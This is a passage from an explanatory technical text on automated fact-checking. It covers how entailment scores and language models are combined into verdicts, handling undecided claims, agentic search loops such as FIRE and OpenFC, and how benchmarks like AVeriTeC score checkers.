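After ranking, the checker must turn a handful of passages into one verdict. The two main methods are to score each passage separately with an entailment model and combine the scores by a fixed rule, or to give all the passages to a language model and ask it for a verdict.

### Scoring each passage, then combining the scores

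An *entailment model* compares two texts, in this case a passage and the claim. It outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train these models on large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs, including pairs made from FEVER.

The model reads one passage at a time, so it gives no verdict on the evidence as a whole. Suppose a checker has three passages with these invented scores:

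| Passage | Supports | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

One rule averages each column, which gives 0.32 for support, 0.27 for contradiction and 0.42 for neither. "Neither" is the highest, so the claim is undecided. Another rule counts only the passages whose support or contradiction score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, passage A supports the claim and passage B contradicts it, so the verdict is conflicting evidence. At a threshold of 0.75, only passage A counts, and the claim is supported.

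A third kind of rule leaves out "neither" altogether. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, weight each passage by its relevance score *R* and calculate

support share = Σ *Rᵢsᵢ* / Σ *Rᵢ*(*sᵢ* + *cᵢ*),

where *s* is the probability of support and *c* the probability of contradiction. A claim is supported if the share is at least 0.52, contradicted if it is 0.48 or less, and undecided in between. If passage B is twice as relevant as each of the others, the share is 1.05 / 2.55 = 0.41, and the claim is contradicted.

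The same nine probabilities have now produced four different verdicts. The verdict depends on the rule as much as on the model, so an accuracy figure for an entailment model means little unless the developers also report the rule.

Averaging lets irrelevant passages outweigh relevant ones. Without passage C, the averages would be 0.45, 0.38 and 0.18, and the claim would be supported. A threshold excludes even scores just below it. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 makes the verdict more definite, not more cautious, because it removes the only evidence against the claim. The claim becomes undecided only above 0.80.

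None of these rules can combine facts from different passages. For example, it takes three passages together to prove the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, but an entailment model should score each one as "neither".

### Giving one model all the passages

A language model can make that connection because it reads the passages together. The system in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, which won a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC claims, calls a 14-billion-parameter model once per claim. The model reads ten passages with their surrounding text, then writes at most ten questions and answers them from the passages. It also rates its agreement with each of four possible verdicts from 1 to 5. The system returns the verdict with the highest rating.

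This method also uses a rule, but it is in the model's instructions or in what the model learned in training, where it is harder to inspect. Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, tell a model to answer "supported" if any web snippet affirms the claim and "refuted" if any snippet contradicts it. Both instructions apply to passages A and B above, and the model has to pick one without further guidance.

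Some checkers combine the two methods. Aletheia, a browser extension by Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), has a language model label each source as supporting, refuting or unrelated to the claim. A second call to a model then turns the labels and the reasons for them into a verdict. Anyone can read the labels, which makes it easier to see which source influenced the verdict.

Other checkers apply fixed rules after the language model has answered. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues used to compare search procedures, the model reports a verdict, a stance for each passage and its confidence in each stance. A program then replaces the verdict with "not enough information" if it fails any of these tests:

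- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage with the matching stance and a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- For "supported", the model must also report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence".
- If the claim reports what someone said, a second call to the model must confirm the speaker, the statement and the time.

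These rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC claims by six points, to 65.0%. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right passage, reasoned that it refuted the claim and labelled it as refuting, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program detected the inconsistency because it found no supporting passage, but it changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

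### What counts as supported?

Developers also have to define the verdicts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give unusually exact definitions. Their tool, VeriScore, measures how many of the claims in a chatbot's answer are supported by the top ten Google results. It treats a claim as a set of parts. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three: the founding, the year and the place. The definitions are:

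- **Supported:** every part has at least one search result that supports it and none that contradicts it.
- **Contradicted:** at least one part has a result that contradicts it and none that supports it.
- **Inconclusive, no evidence:** at least one part has no result for or against it.
- **Inconclusive, conflict:** at least one part has results on both sides.

Support therefore requires evidence for every part of the claim, while a single wrong year is enough for a contradiction. The definitions can also overlap. Suppose a chatbot gives the year as 1995, but the search results give 1993 and don't mention California. The claim is then both contradicted and inconclusive. "Contradicted" is the sensible verdict because nothing about California could make the claim true, but the checker needs a rule that puts it first.

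Checking the parts of a claim separately can miss the connection between them, as with the claim about federal spending under Obama. Another claim was that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified his reputation" as one of the world's best martial artists. Supporting it takes evidence that the victory strengthened his reputation, not just evidence that he had both. Song and colleagues had three people judge this claim, and no two of them agreed.

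People checked 320 claims for the study and found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and 9 contradicted. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. This doesn't affect their score, which counts only supported claims, but readers can no longer distinguish a false claim from one that nobody could confirm.

VeriScore may find few contradictions partly because it sends each claim to Google word for word and reads only the snippets, which favours pages that repeat the claim. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims by hand to see what the snippets had missed. Two were too vague to check, the full web page confirmed one, and further searching found weak evidence against another. The other 11 stayed unresolved, so better searching would probably have settled only a minority of the inconclusive claims.

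### Why undecided is the hardest verdict

"Supported" and "contradicted" each describe one situation, whereas "undecided" covers at least five.

| Why the claim is undecided | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published the answer | Covid-19 vaccine production might kill 500,000 sharks | Finding out where the claim came from |
| The search missed the answer | "Google Angular supports dependency injection": only a notice at the foot of the page links the software to Google | Reading the whole page, or a new query |
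| The sources conflict | Passages A and B above | Working out which source is more reliable |
| The claim is vague | Archaeologists found Roman weapons near the Colosseum one summer afternoon | Context that identifies the event |
| The model or the rule held back | The Labor Day claim | A better model or rule |

The last cause is easy to mistake for a failed search. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their checker returned as undecided although the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". In 33 cases, the model had received all the annotated evidence, so searching again could not have helped. The model itself had chosen "not enough information" in 15 of these cases, and the program's rules had overturned its verdict in the other 18. However, these claims came with small collections of evidence that were easy to search, and failed searches would account for more of the errors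 on the open web.

Undecided claims are also hard to recognise because the model has to detect that evidence is missing. A passage that contradicts a claim usually contains the conflicting fact, but several passages can be relevant to an undecided claim and still not settle it when taken together. Search results are often relevant but insufficient in this way, as the passages in DRUID were. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the undecided claims or those with conflicting evidence.

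### False claims that no page refutes

Some false claims stay undecided however well the checker searches. In the 75 cases that Glockner and colleagues studied, professional fact-checkers usually had to establish what a claim was based on. Glockner and colleagues call this a *source guarantee*. One claim was that people in Holland were protesting against Covid-19 measures. The protest was actually about gas extraction, but an article about a gas protest refutes the claim only if the checker has established that both concern the same event. The checker would also need a reason to doubt the claim before searching for that article.

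It can be hard to tell in advance which claims are like this. The claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate sounds like one that official statistics could settle, but the fact-checkers found no comparable statistics. They refuted the claim by tracing it to a ten-year-old report.

A checker may well return "supported" for such claims, even though "undecided" would be reasonable. Glockner and colleagues looked at the search results for 100 false claims in the MultiFC dataset, after an automatic filter found no leaked fact-checks for them. They found evidence supporting 40 of the claims. For 35 of these, the evidence was misinformation, and the other 5 claims had become true later. Only 15 claims had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check. Another 22 had refuting evidence only because the filter had missed a leaked fact-check, and a new claim wouldn't have a fact-check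 yet.

### Evidence for claims labelled "not enough information"

The gold verdict can also be disputed. Kolli and colleagues examined 150 FEVER claims labelled "not enough info" for which their checker had found evidence, either in a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia or on the web. For more than 70% of these claims, at least one of two graduate students judged the evidence sufficient for the checker's verdict.

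This does not mean that 70% of FEVER's undecided labels are wrong, because the sample included only claims for which the checker had consistently found evidence. The students could also see the checker's verdict, which may have influenced them, and the instructions for the web stage allowed the model to answer only "supported" or "refuted". The original annotators searched only Wikipedia, so a label could be right for Wikipedia but out of date once the checker could use the whole web.

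The two students also often disagreed. They gave the same answer in 70.7% of cases, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.385, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that both students accepted the evidence for only about 46% of the claims. If two trained people given the same evidence disagree on nearly a third of the claims, some of a checker's "errors" on undecided claims are differences of opinion about how much evidence is enough.

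### Entailment models and language models on the same passages

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave an entailment model and three small language models the same five sentences for each of 2,035 scientific claims. The table shows each model's macro-F1 and its recall for each verdict.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall: supported | Recall: contradicted | Recall: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.316 | 68% | 89% | 5% |
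| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 82% | 27% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 74% | 39% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 63% | 80% | 96% |

Most of the errors came from the verdict rule rather than the entailment model. The formula for the support share ignores the probability of "neither", however high it is. For one undecided claim, "neither" made up 97% of the weighted probability, but the verdict was "supported" because the remainder leaned slightly towards support, with a share of 0.551. The system misjudged 978 of the 1,025 undecided claims, and for 61.5% of these, "neither" had more than 90% of the probability.

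Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left "neither" out of the rule so that one decisive sentence could outweigh four irrelevant ones. They chose this rule over two others because it scored best on 166 development claims. But none of those claims were undecided, so a rule could only score points by choosing "supported" or "contradicted". Adding a limit on "neither" afterwards would not have fully solved the problem, because in another example "neither" had 96% of the probability and the correct verdict was "supported".

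The comparison is harder to interpret because all the contradicted claims came from one dataset, SciFact, and all the undecided ones from the other, CliniFact, a collection of clinical research claims. On SciFact alone, the entailment model reached 74% accuracy and the language models 70 to 78%. The language models' advantage therefore came mainly from recognising missing evidence. Current language models are far more capable than these three, so the gap is probably wider now, although a better rule would narrow it.

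### Two, three or five labels

The choice of labels also affects how accurate a checker appears to be. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested this on 17,856 claims from PolitiFact. They started with five labels, from "true" to "false", and merged them into three and then two. These are the results for their best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, using web search results:

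| Labels | Macro-F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| True, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false | 0.351 | 0.200 |
| Mostly true, half true, mostly false | 0.550 | 0.333 |
| Mostly true, mostly false | 0.747 | 0.500 |

Guessing also gets easier with fewer labels, but this explains only part of the rise. The model scored 19% of the way from guessing to a perfect score with five labels, 33% with three and 49% with two. Many of its mistakes must have been between neighbouring labels, such as "true" and "mostly true", which stop counting as mistakes when the labels are merged.

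Merging labels also changes what the results mean. In the two-label version, Sahitaj and colleagues counted "half true" as "mostly true", which made 47% of the claims mostly false. Counting it as "mostly false" would have raised the share to 67%. Anyone who uses a checker to report how often politicians or chatbots say false things has to make the same choice, and it affects the figure they report.

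"Half true" and "undecided" are different kinds of label. There may be excellent evidence that a half-true claim is accurate but leaves out something important. An undecided claim might be completely true or completely false. None of the PolitiFact schemes has a label for missing evidence, so the model had to guess how true a claim was even when the search had found nothing useful.

It seems best to record more labels than the final report needs, because developers can merge labels later but can't recover a distinction the checker never recorded. Asking for more labels can affect accuracy, though. Song and colleagues asked four language models to choose from either two or three labels, then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" before scoring. With three labels, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.813 to 0.841, while the other three models' scores fell by between 0.010 and 0.017.

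### Fewer verdicts, fewer errors

A checker can also withhold a verdict if its confidence score is below an *abstention threshold*. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes this using *coverage*, the share of claims on which the checker returns a verdict, and *selective risk*, the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, but it lowers selective risk only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower scores than right ones.

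Models differ in how readily they commit to a verdict, even without an explicit threshold. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on identical evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. The evidence consisted of the annotators' own answers mixed with passages written for other claims. The table counts every verdict except "not enough information" as a commitment, including "conflicting evidence".

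| Model | Committed | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 203 | 153 | 50 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 146 | 118 | 28 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 159 | 121 | 38 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |

The larger Qwen model gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts of "supported" or "contradicted" than the smaller one, but also 35 fewer right ones. Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with an undecided one. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and an undecided one a penalty of *d*. The smaller model answered "not enough information" 93 times and the larger one 151 times, so their total penalties are 50 + 93*d* and 28 + 151*d*. The larger model has the lower penalty if *d* is below 0.38. A newspaper that would much rather print nothing than an error should therefore choose the larger model,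 although the smaller one got more claims right overall.

Withholding verdicts lowers a checker's error rate only if the checker holds back on the claims it would have got wrong. Nemotron committed to a verdict least often and still had the lowest share of right verdicts, though with only 79 commitments the difference from the other models may be chance. A system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) withheld 6 of 95 verdicts, and its accuracy on the remaining claims was still slightly below that of the best system that answered everything.

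A verdict can be more reliable when two models agree on it. In the study of scientific claims, Qwen3 was right 81% of the time overall and 91% of the time when the entailment model agreed with it, but the two agreed on only 31% of the claims. When Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues changed the verdict to "not enough evidence" wherever the models disagreed, they corrected 11 of Qwen3's errors but made 133 of its correct verdicts wrong.

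That rule used the label "not enough evidence" both when the passages were insufficient to decide a claim and when the models disagreed. Insufficient evidence is a finding about the passages, and it can be right or wrong. Disagreement shows only that the checker is unsure, which can happen even when the passages are sufficient. If the checker reports the two separately, an editor can send the doubtful verdicts to a person and the claims without enough evidence back to the search stage.

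Models also sometimes give a definite verdict when they shouldn't. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' answers and left only the passages written for other claims. The two Qwen models, and two multi-step procedures built from them, still returned a definite verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can have learned about a well-known claim in training or can find a useful fact in a passage written for another claim. But a reader who sees a verdict beside a list of passages would assume that the verdict was based on them.

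## When is it worth searching again?

A checker that searches only once has to work with whatever it finds, but one that works in a *loop* reads its results before choosing the next step. In the nostril example, the passage didn't mention sleep, so a checker working in a loop could have searched again for "nasal cycle during sleep".

Sometimes the right query depends on an earlier result. To check where the founder of Acme was born, a checker must first learn that the founder is Mira, then search for Mira's birthplace. But searching repeatedly takes more work than searching once, and each extra page could mislead the checker.

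### The loop and its exits

Developers call a language model that chooses its own next step an *agent*. A typical fact-checking agent runs a loop like this:

```
evidence = nothing
calls = 0
while calls < 30:
    action = model's choice, given the claim and evidence
    if action is a verdict:            return it
    if action repeats an earlier one:  leave the loop
    result = run the search, or open the page
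    add result to evidence
    calls = calls + 1
return the model's verdict on the evidence so far
```

The budget here is 30 calls, but some checkers allow only four or five searches. The loop ends when the model gives a verdict, repeats itself, or runs out of budget. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) notes that stopping therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model was confident. A checker should record why the loop ended, because a verdict forced by the budget deserves less trust than one the model gave on its own.

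Many checkers let the model judge when it has enough evidence. *HALT* (2026) describes a stricter rule for question answering. The system lists the facts needed for the answer, compares each with the retrieved sentences and, by default, stops searching only when every fact has a match. For the Acme claim, the list would have three entries: who founded Acme, where she was born, and which country that place is in.

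### Stopping when the model is confident

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model skip searching altogether. Their checker, FIRE, follows the rule

*f*(*c*, *E*, *k*) = a verdict if the model is confident, otherwise a new query,

where *c* is the claim, *E* the evidence so far and *k* what the model remembers from its training. *E* starts out empty, and each search adds its snippets. After a fixed number of searches, the model has to answer "true" or "false", since FIRE has no "undecided". It also stops if two queries in a row are nearly identical. In a preliminary test, this cut search costs by a third with no loss of accuracy.

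Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with three earlier checkers on 559 claims, mostly from language models' answers. The table shows the total costs with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The last two columns combine the published results for three datasets.

| Checker | Language-model cost | Search cost | True claims accepted | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $3.67 | 56% | 82% |
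| Factcheck-GPT | $1.28 | not given | 72% | 63% |
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | 80% | 60% |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 87% | 54% |
| FIRE without search | $0.11 | none | 86% | 44% |

FIRE spent 7.6 times less on the language model and 16.5 times less on searches than the earlier checkers did on average. Xie and colleagues also report slightly better performance, but that result comes from the larger GPT-4o. With that model, FIRE scored best on 7 of 18 measures and SAFE on 6, and the savings were only about fivefold.

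FIRE spent $0.20 on searches to reach 559 verdicts. At about a tenth of a cent per search, that pays for some 190 searches, so at least two-thirds of the verdicts came from the model's memory alone. SAFE, by comparison, ran about five searches per claim.

If the model is confident but wrong, it skips the search that could have corrected it. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE missed 46% of the false claims, more than any of the three checkers that always search. A verdict from memory also gives the reader no page to check, and the model's memory doesn't cover events after its training. Xie and colleagues traced 16 of the 135 errors they examined to facts the model had remembered wrongly and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence.

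The model's confidence also depended on how it had to answer. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini mostly answered without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when it was instructed not to write it out. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so this kind of confidence is a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

On another 631 claims, requiring the model to search at least once raised the share of false claims caught from 74% to 78%, but lowered the share of true claims accepted from 84% to 81%. Because there were three times as many true claims as false ones, the model lost more correct verdicts than it gained. Search costs also almost doubled.

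*EMULATE* (Hong, Luo and Wan, 2025) uses separate model calls to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and to give the verdict, with at most four searches per claim. Using GPT-4.1, it had a higher macro-F1 than FIRE on all three datasets, by 2 to 5 points, because it accepted more true claims. However, it caught fewer of the false claims on all three, for example 72% against FIRE's 81% on the largest.

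### Training a model to choose its next step

FIRE has only one tool, a search engine. *DEFAME* (2024) describes a checker that chooses among several tools and sources as it works, and can also handle images. Both use written instructions to guide a general-purpose model.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to make these choices. The model has two tools. "Search" returns Google results with snippets, and "visit" opens a page and has another model summarise the parts relevant to a stated goal. The environment hides fact-checking sites, undated pages and pages published after the claim. The model can make up to 30 tool calls before it returns one of four verdicts.

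In the first stage of training, a larger model investigates claims. From the second step onwards, GPT-5.1 reviews each step before it takes effect and can revise the reasoning, the query or the decision to stop. This matters because a bad query affects everything the model reads afterwards. GPT-5.1 never sees the correct verdict and cannot supply one, so if it rejects a verdict, the investigating model has to write a new one. Wang and colleagues kept 4,361 investigations that reached the correct verdict with more than three tool calls, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

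The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. It uses 7,483 claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three tries. For each claim, the model makes eight attempts, and each receives the reward

*R* = *R*(outcome) + *w* × *R*(tools) + *R*(format).

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 0.05 for well-formed output. The tool reward is at most 0.15, and its weight *w* depends on the number of calls *t*:

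*w* = min(1, 2^(−⌊(*t* − *t*min)/2⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and *t*min is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt that used more than three. If *t*min is 5, an attempt with 5 or 6 calls gets the full bonus, one with 7 or 8 gets half, and one with 9 or 10 gets a quarter. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no bonus, so the model can't earn it by hardly searching. As written, the formula also gives the bonus to some wrong attempts, but these can score at most 0.20, while a correct attempt scores at least 1.

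Training then compares each attempt with the other seven. It multiplies the resulting adjustment by 1.5 if the claim's gold verdict is undecided and by 1.2 if the evidence conflicts. Without this extra weight, the model was learning almost nothing from undecided claims by the end of training.

### What OpenFC's results show

Wang and colleagues tested OpenFC on six datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of tool calls per claim where they report it.

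| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus | Climate-FEVER | HealthFC | Average | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 48.0 | 52.7 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 57.8 | 68.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 30.0 | 50.6 | 2.3 |
| DEFAME | 60.0 | 66.5 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 39.1 | 55.9 | 53.4 | 14.9 |
| MiroThink-30B with tools | 72.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 60.5 | 17.5 |
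| GPT-5.4, no search | 53.4 | 79.3 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 77.0 | 79.3 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 45.6 | 55.9 | 65.0 | not given |
| OpenFC, first stage only | 66.2 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 57.7 | 9.9 |
| OpenFC | 75.4 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 9.1 |

OpenFC, a small model, had the highest average accuracy, 70.4%, with 9.1 calls per claim. But it had trained on other claims from the first three datasets, where it averaged 84.1%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.4 with search. On the other three, the two were nearly tied, at 56.7% and 56.1%.

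Some of the improvement may come from OpenFC learning which kinds of claim tend to be false, rather than from better searching. The earlier QuanTemp++ model, which did almost as well without evidence, may have learned the same thing. Wang and colleagues don't report OpenFC's accuracy with the tools switched off, which would help to separate the two effects.

They did test each part of the training on four of the datasets:

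| Training | AVeriTeC | SciFact | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, uncorrected steps | 65.8 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 9.9 |
| Imitation, corrected steps | 66.2 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 9.9 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 52.5 | 8.0 |
| With verdict weights | 74.0 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 58.8 | 6.4 |
| With tool reward | 70.6 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 60.0 | 8.2 |
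| With both | 75.4 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 9.1 |

Correcting the steps helped on every dataset, though only slightly on AVeriTeC. Plain reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the three familiar datasets but lowered it by 10 points on ClaimPlus, whose claims the model had not trained on. The complete method recovered that loss and added 3.1 points, or five of the 160 claims. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Both versions that used the tool reward made more calls than plain reinforcement learning.

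The second stage made the queries less repetitive. On QuanTemp++, the share of queries that exactly repeated an earlier one fell from 8.3% to 0.2%. But new queries often returned much the same material. Wang and colleagues measured how much the results of each search differed from everything already found, and this rose only from 13.7% to 14.7%.

The extra weight on undecided claims had a limited effect. On AVeriTeC, OpenFC identified only 11% of them, compared with 13% after the first stage. When it answered "not enough information", it was right 57% of the time, up from 9%.

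### When searching lowers accuracy

Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 53.4% to 77.0%. The model's built-in search did not have the date and site filters applied to OpenFC, so it may have found fact-checks of the same claims. It is therefore unclear how much of this gain would carry over to new claims.

On the 750 health claims in HealthFC, search lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.5% to 55.9%, though macro-F1 hardly changed. Medical experts judged the evidence insufficient for 423 of the claims. GPT-5.4 classified 60% of these correctly without search but only 46% with it, a loss of about 59 correct verdicts. Search also added about 25 correct verdicts on refuted claims and lost 8 on supported ones.

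A likely explanation is that the web has many pages with confident claims about treatments that have never had a good trial. Finding such a page can lead a model to answer "supported" or "refuted", whereas the experts relied on systematic reviews and clinical trials. A program that always answered "not enough information" would score 56.4% on this dataset, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with search and a point less than OpenFC.

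### Stopping too early

Stronger models can also stop too soon. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* describes a loop modelled on FIRE, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the first search results and either answered or asked for a second search. It asked for a second search on only 16 of 63 AVeriTeC claims. The loop got 30 claims right and a single search got 24, but at least 17 of the loop's 33 errors were on claims the model had answered without a second search. On 55 climate claims, the loop got 31 right and the single search got 33.

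The second search returned eight passages instead of three, so some of the improvement on AVeriTeC may come from the extra passages. Both methods did much worse than the same model given only the claims, though these old claims may have been in its training data.

Early stopping is common in other kinds of search too. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which agents trained to search answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents on shopping tasks with 88 pages of results. In all 50 failures of GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest tasks, the model bought an acceptable product from the first page and never reached the best one. A checker that accepts the first plausible page has the same weakness, and its verdict depends largely on how the search engine ranks results.

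### Searching until something agrees

A longer search can also make errors more likely if the checker will stop for only one kind of evidence. Suppose a claim is false, and each search has a 10% chance of finding a page that seems to support it. If the checker stops at the first such page and otherwise keeps going, its chance of wrongly accepting the claim after *n* searches is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That is 10% after one search, 41% after five and 65% after ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real searches are not independent. The one-sided rule creates a built-in tendency to accept the claim. A checker avoids this if it treats contradictions the same way, or if it searches a fixed number of times and then weighs everything it found.

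Models can also favour one side when choosing what to look for. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this form of confirmation bias, which affects what evidence models select rather than how they interpret it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the order of the evidence affected answers more when agents searched for and opened documents themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. What an agent reads first can influence its next query.

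Some newer checkers try to prevent this. *ToE* (2026) gives its agent eight possible actions, including searching for counter-evidence, and allows at most five searches per claim. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) rewards its system during training for the steps of its investigation as well as for the verdict. OpenFC's instructions tell the model to look for evidence on both sides.

### Searching on for nothing

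Agents also keep searching when they have good reason to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. The agents judged 97 to 100% of the results from a failing tool to be useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284, although it would have been right on 114 of them if made to answer at that point.

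Telling smaller models their budget mostly made them wait until the last permitted action to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, these models made about twice as many calls to a failing tool with no more success. A rule outside the model that made it answer after five useless results in a row did help, raising success on FEVER claims by 13 to 20 percentage points.

A working checker shouldn't copy that rule exactly. The FEVER test had only two possible answers, so even a guess was right half the time. After five useless results, a checker should try another source or return "undecided" rather than answer from memory.

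Longer searches don't always deliver more evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model a choice of search methods, plus tools to read and rerank passages, and let it run for up to 12 steps. With the full evidence collections, 119 of 293 investigations ended because the model judged them complete, 103 reached the step limit, and 71 ended because the model repeated itself.

Of 128 Wikipedia claims with known evidence, 109 reached the verdict stage with all of their evidence after a single search. The agent found all the evidence for 98 claims but left some of it out of its final selection for 13 of them, so only 85 reached the verdict stage with complete evidence. A loop should therefore keep promising passages until the end.

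### Paying for another search

Whether another search is worthwhile depends on how many verdicts it corrects and how many it spoils. If it turns a share *r* of verdicts from wrong to right and a share *d* from right to wrong, it pays when

(*r* − *d*) × *V* > *s*,

where *V* is the value of one more correct verdict and *s* is the extra cost per claim.

On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the agent tested by Pavlíček and colleagues corrected 13 of the verdicts reached with a single search but made 7 correct ones wrong. It used nearly ten more model calls per claim, or roughly 160 for each additional correct verdict, and the net gain of six could be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it corrected 75 verdicts and made 86 correct ones wrong, so on those figures the extra searching wasn't worth doing. The agent used a small model without special training, and the results for OpenFC suggest that training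 can make repeated searching more useful, at least on familiar kinds of claim.

OpenFC averages 6.7 searches and 2.4 page visits per claim. At half a cent per search, the price of Google's old service, the searches for 1,000 claims would cost about $34, compared with $5 at one search per claim. Running the models costs extra.

It takes less work to look further only when the first verdict is undecided. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) does this to check whether a scientific paper supports a claim that cites it. The system reads the paper's abstract and opens the full text only if the abstract isn't enough to decide. It stopped at the abstract in 67% of cases, and its accuracy was 86.7%, 4.5 points above the best system that read only abstracts. The test had 91 claims, so the difference is about four claims.

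The saving depends on the first model answering "not enough information" when the abstracts don't settle a claim. Given only the abstracts, GPT-5.4 gave that label to 33% of the supported claims. A two-stage system would then check these claims against the full text, which costs money but can still produce a correct verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, labelling 34% of the undecided claims "supported", and a system that used it for the first stage would never open the full text for those claims.

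## How often are the verdicts right, and what limits them?

On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, leading checkers give the same verdict as the annotators about three-quarters of the time. GPT-5.4 with web search reached 77.0%, and OpenFC and HerO came within two points of that. A program that always answered "refuted" would reach 61%. How well such a figure measures a checker depends on what the test counts as right, which claims it uses and which language model the checker runs on.

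### A right verdict needs matching evidence

AVeriTeC's official score is stricter than accuracy. A verdict counts only if the checker's evidence is close enough to the annotators' evidence, which is a short list of questions and answers. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe how they scored a competition this way:

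1. Take the first ten question-answer pairs that the checker submits.
2. Compare each one with each of the annotators' pairs using METEOR, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.
3. Match the two lists so that the total is as high as possible, using each pair at most once.
4. Divide the total by the number of annotators' pairs. If the result is below 0.25, the claim scores zero. Otherwise it scores 1 for a correct verdict.

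The evidence score is therefore

*u* = (1 / |*Y*|) × max Σ *f*(*ŷ*, *y*),

where *Y* is the annotators' list, *f* is METEOR, and the sum runs over the matched pairs. Suppose the annotators wrote two pairs and the checker submits two, with these invented METEOR scores:

| Checker's pair | Annotators' pair 1 | Annotators' pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The best match puts A with 2 and B with 1, for a score of 0.85 / 2 = 0.43. Pair A alone would score 0.25 and just pass, while pair B alone would score 0.23 and fail, even if it settled the claim. Submitting A twice would score 0.45, more than A and B together, although the second copy adds no information. The organisers saw the same effect on a smaller scale when they added two copies of every question to their own baseline system. Its evidence score rose by 2 points and its final score by half a point.

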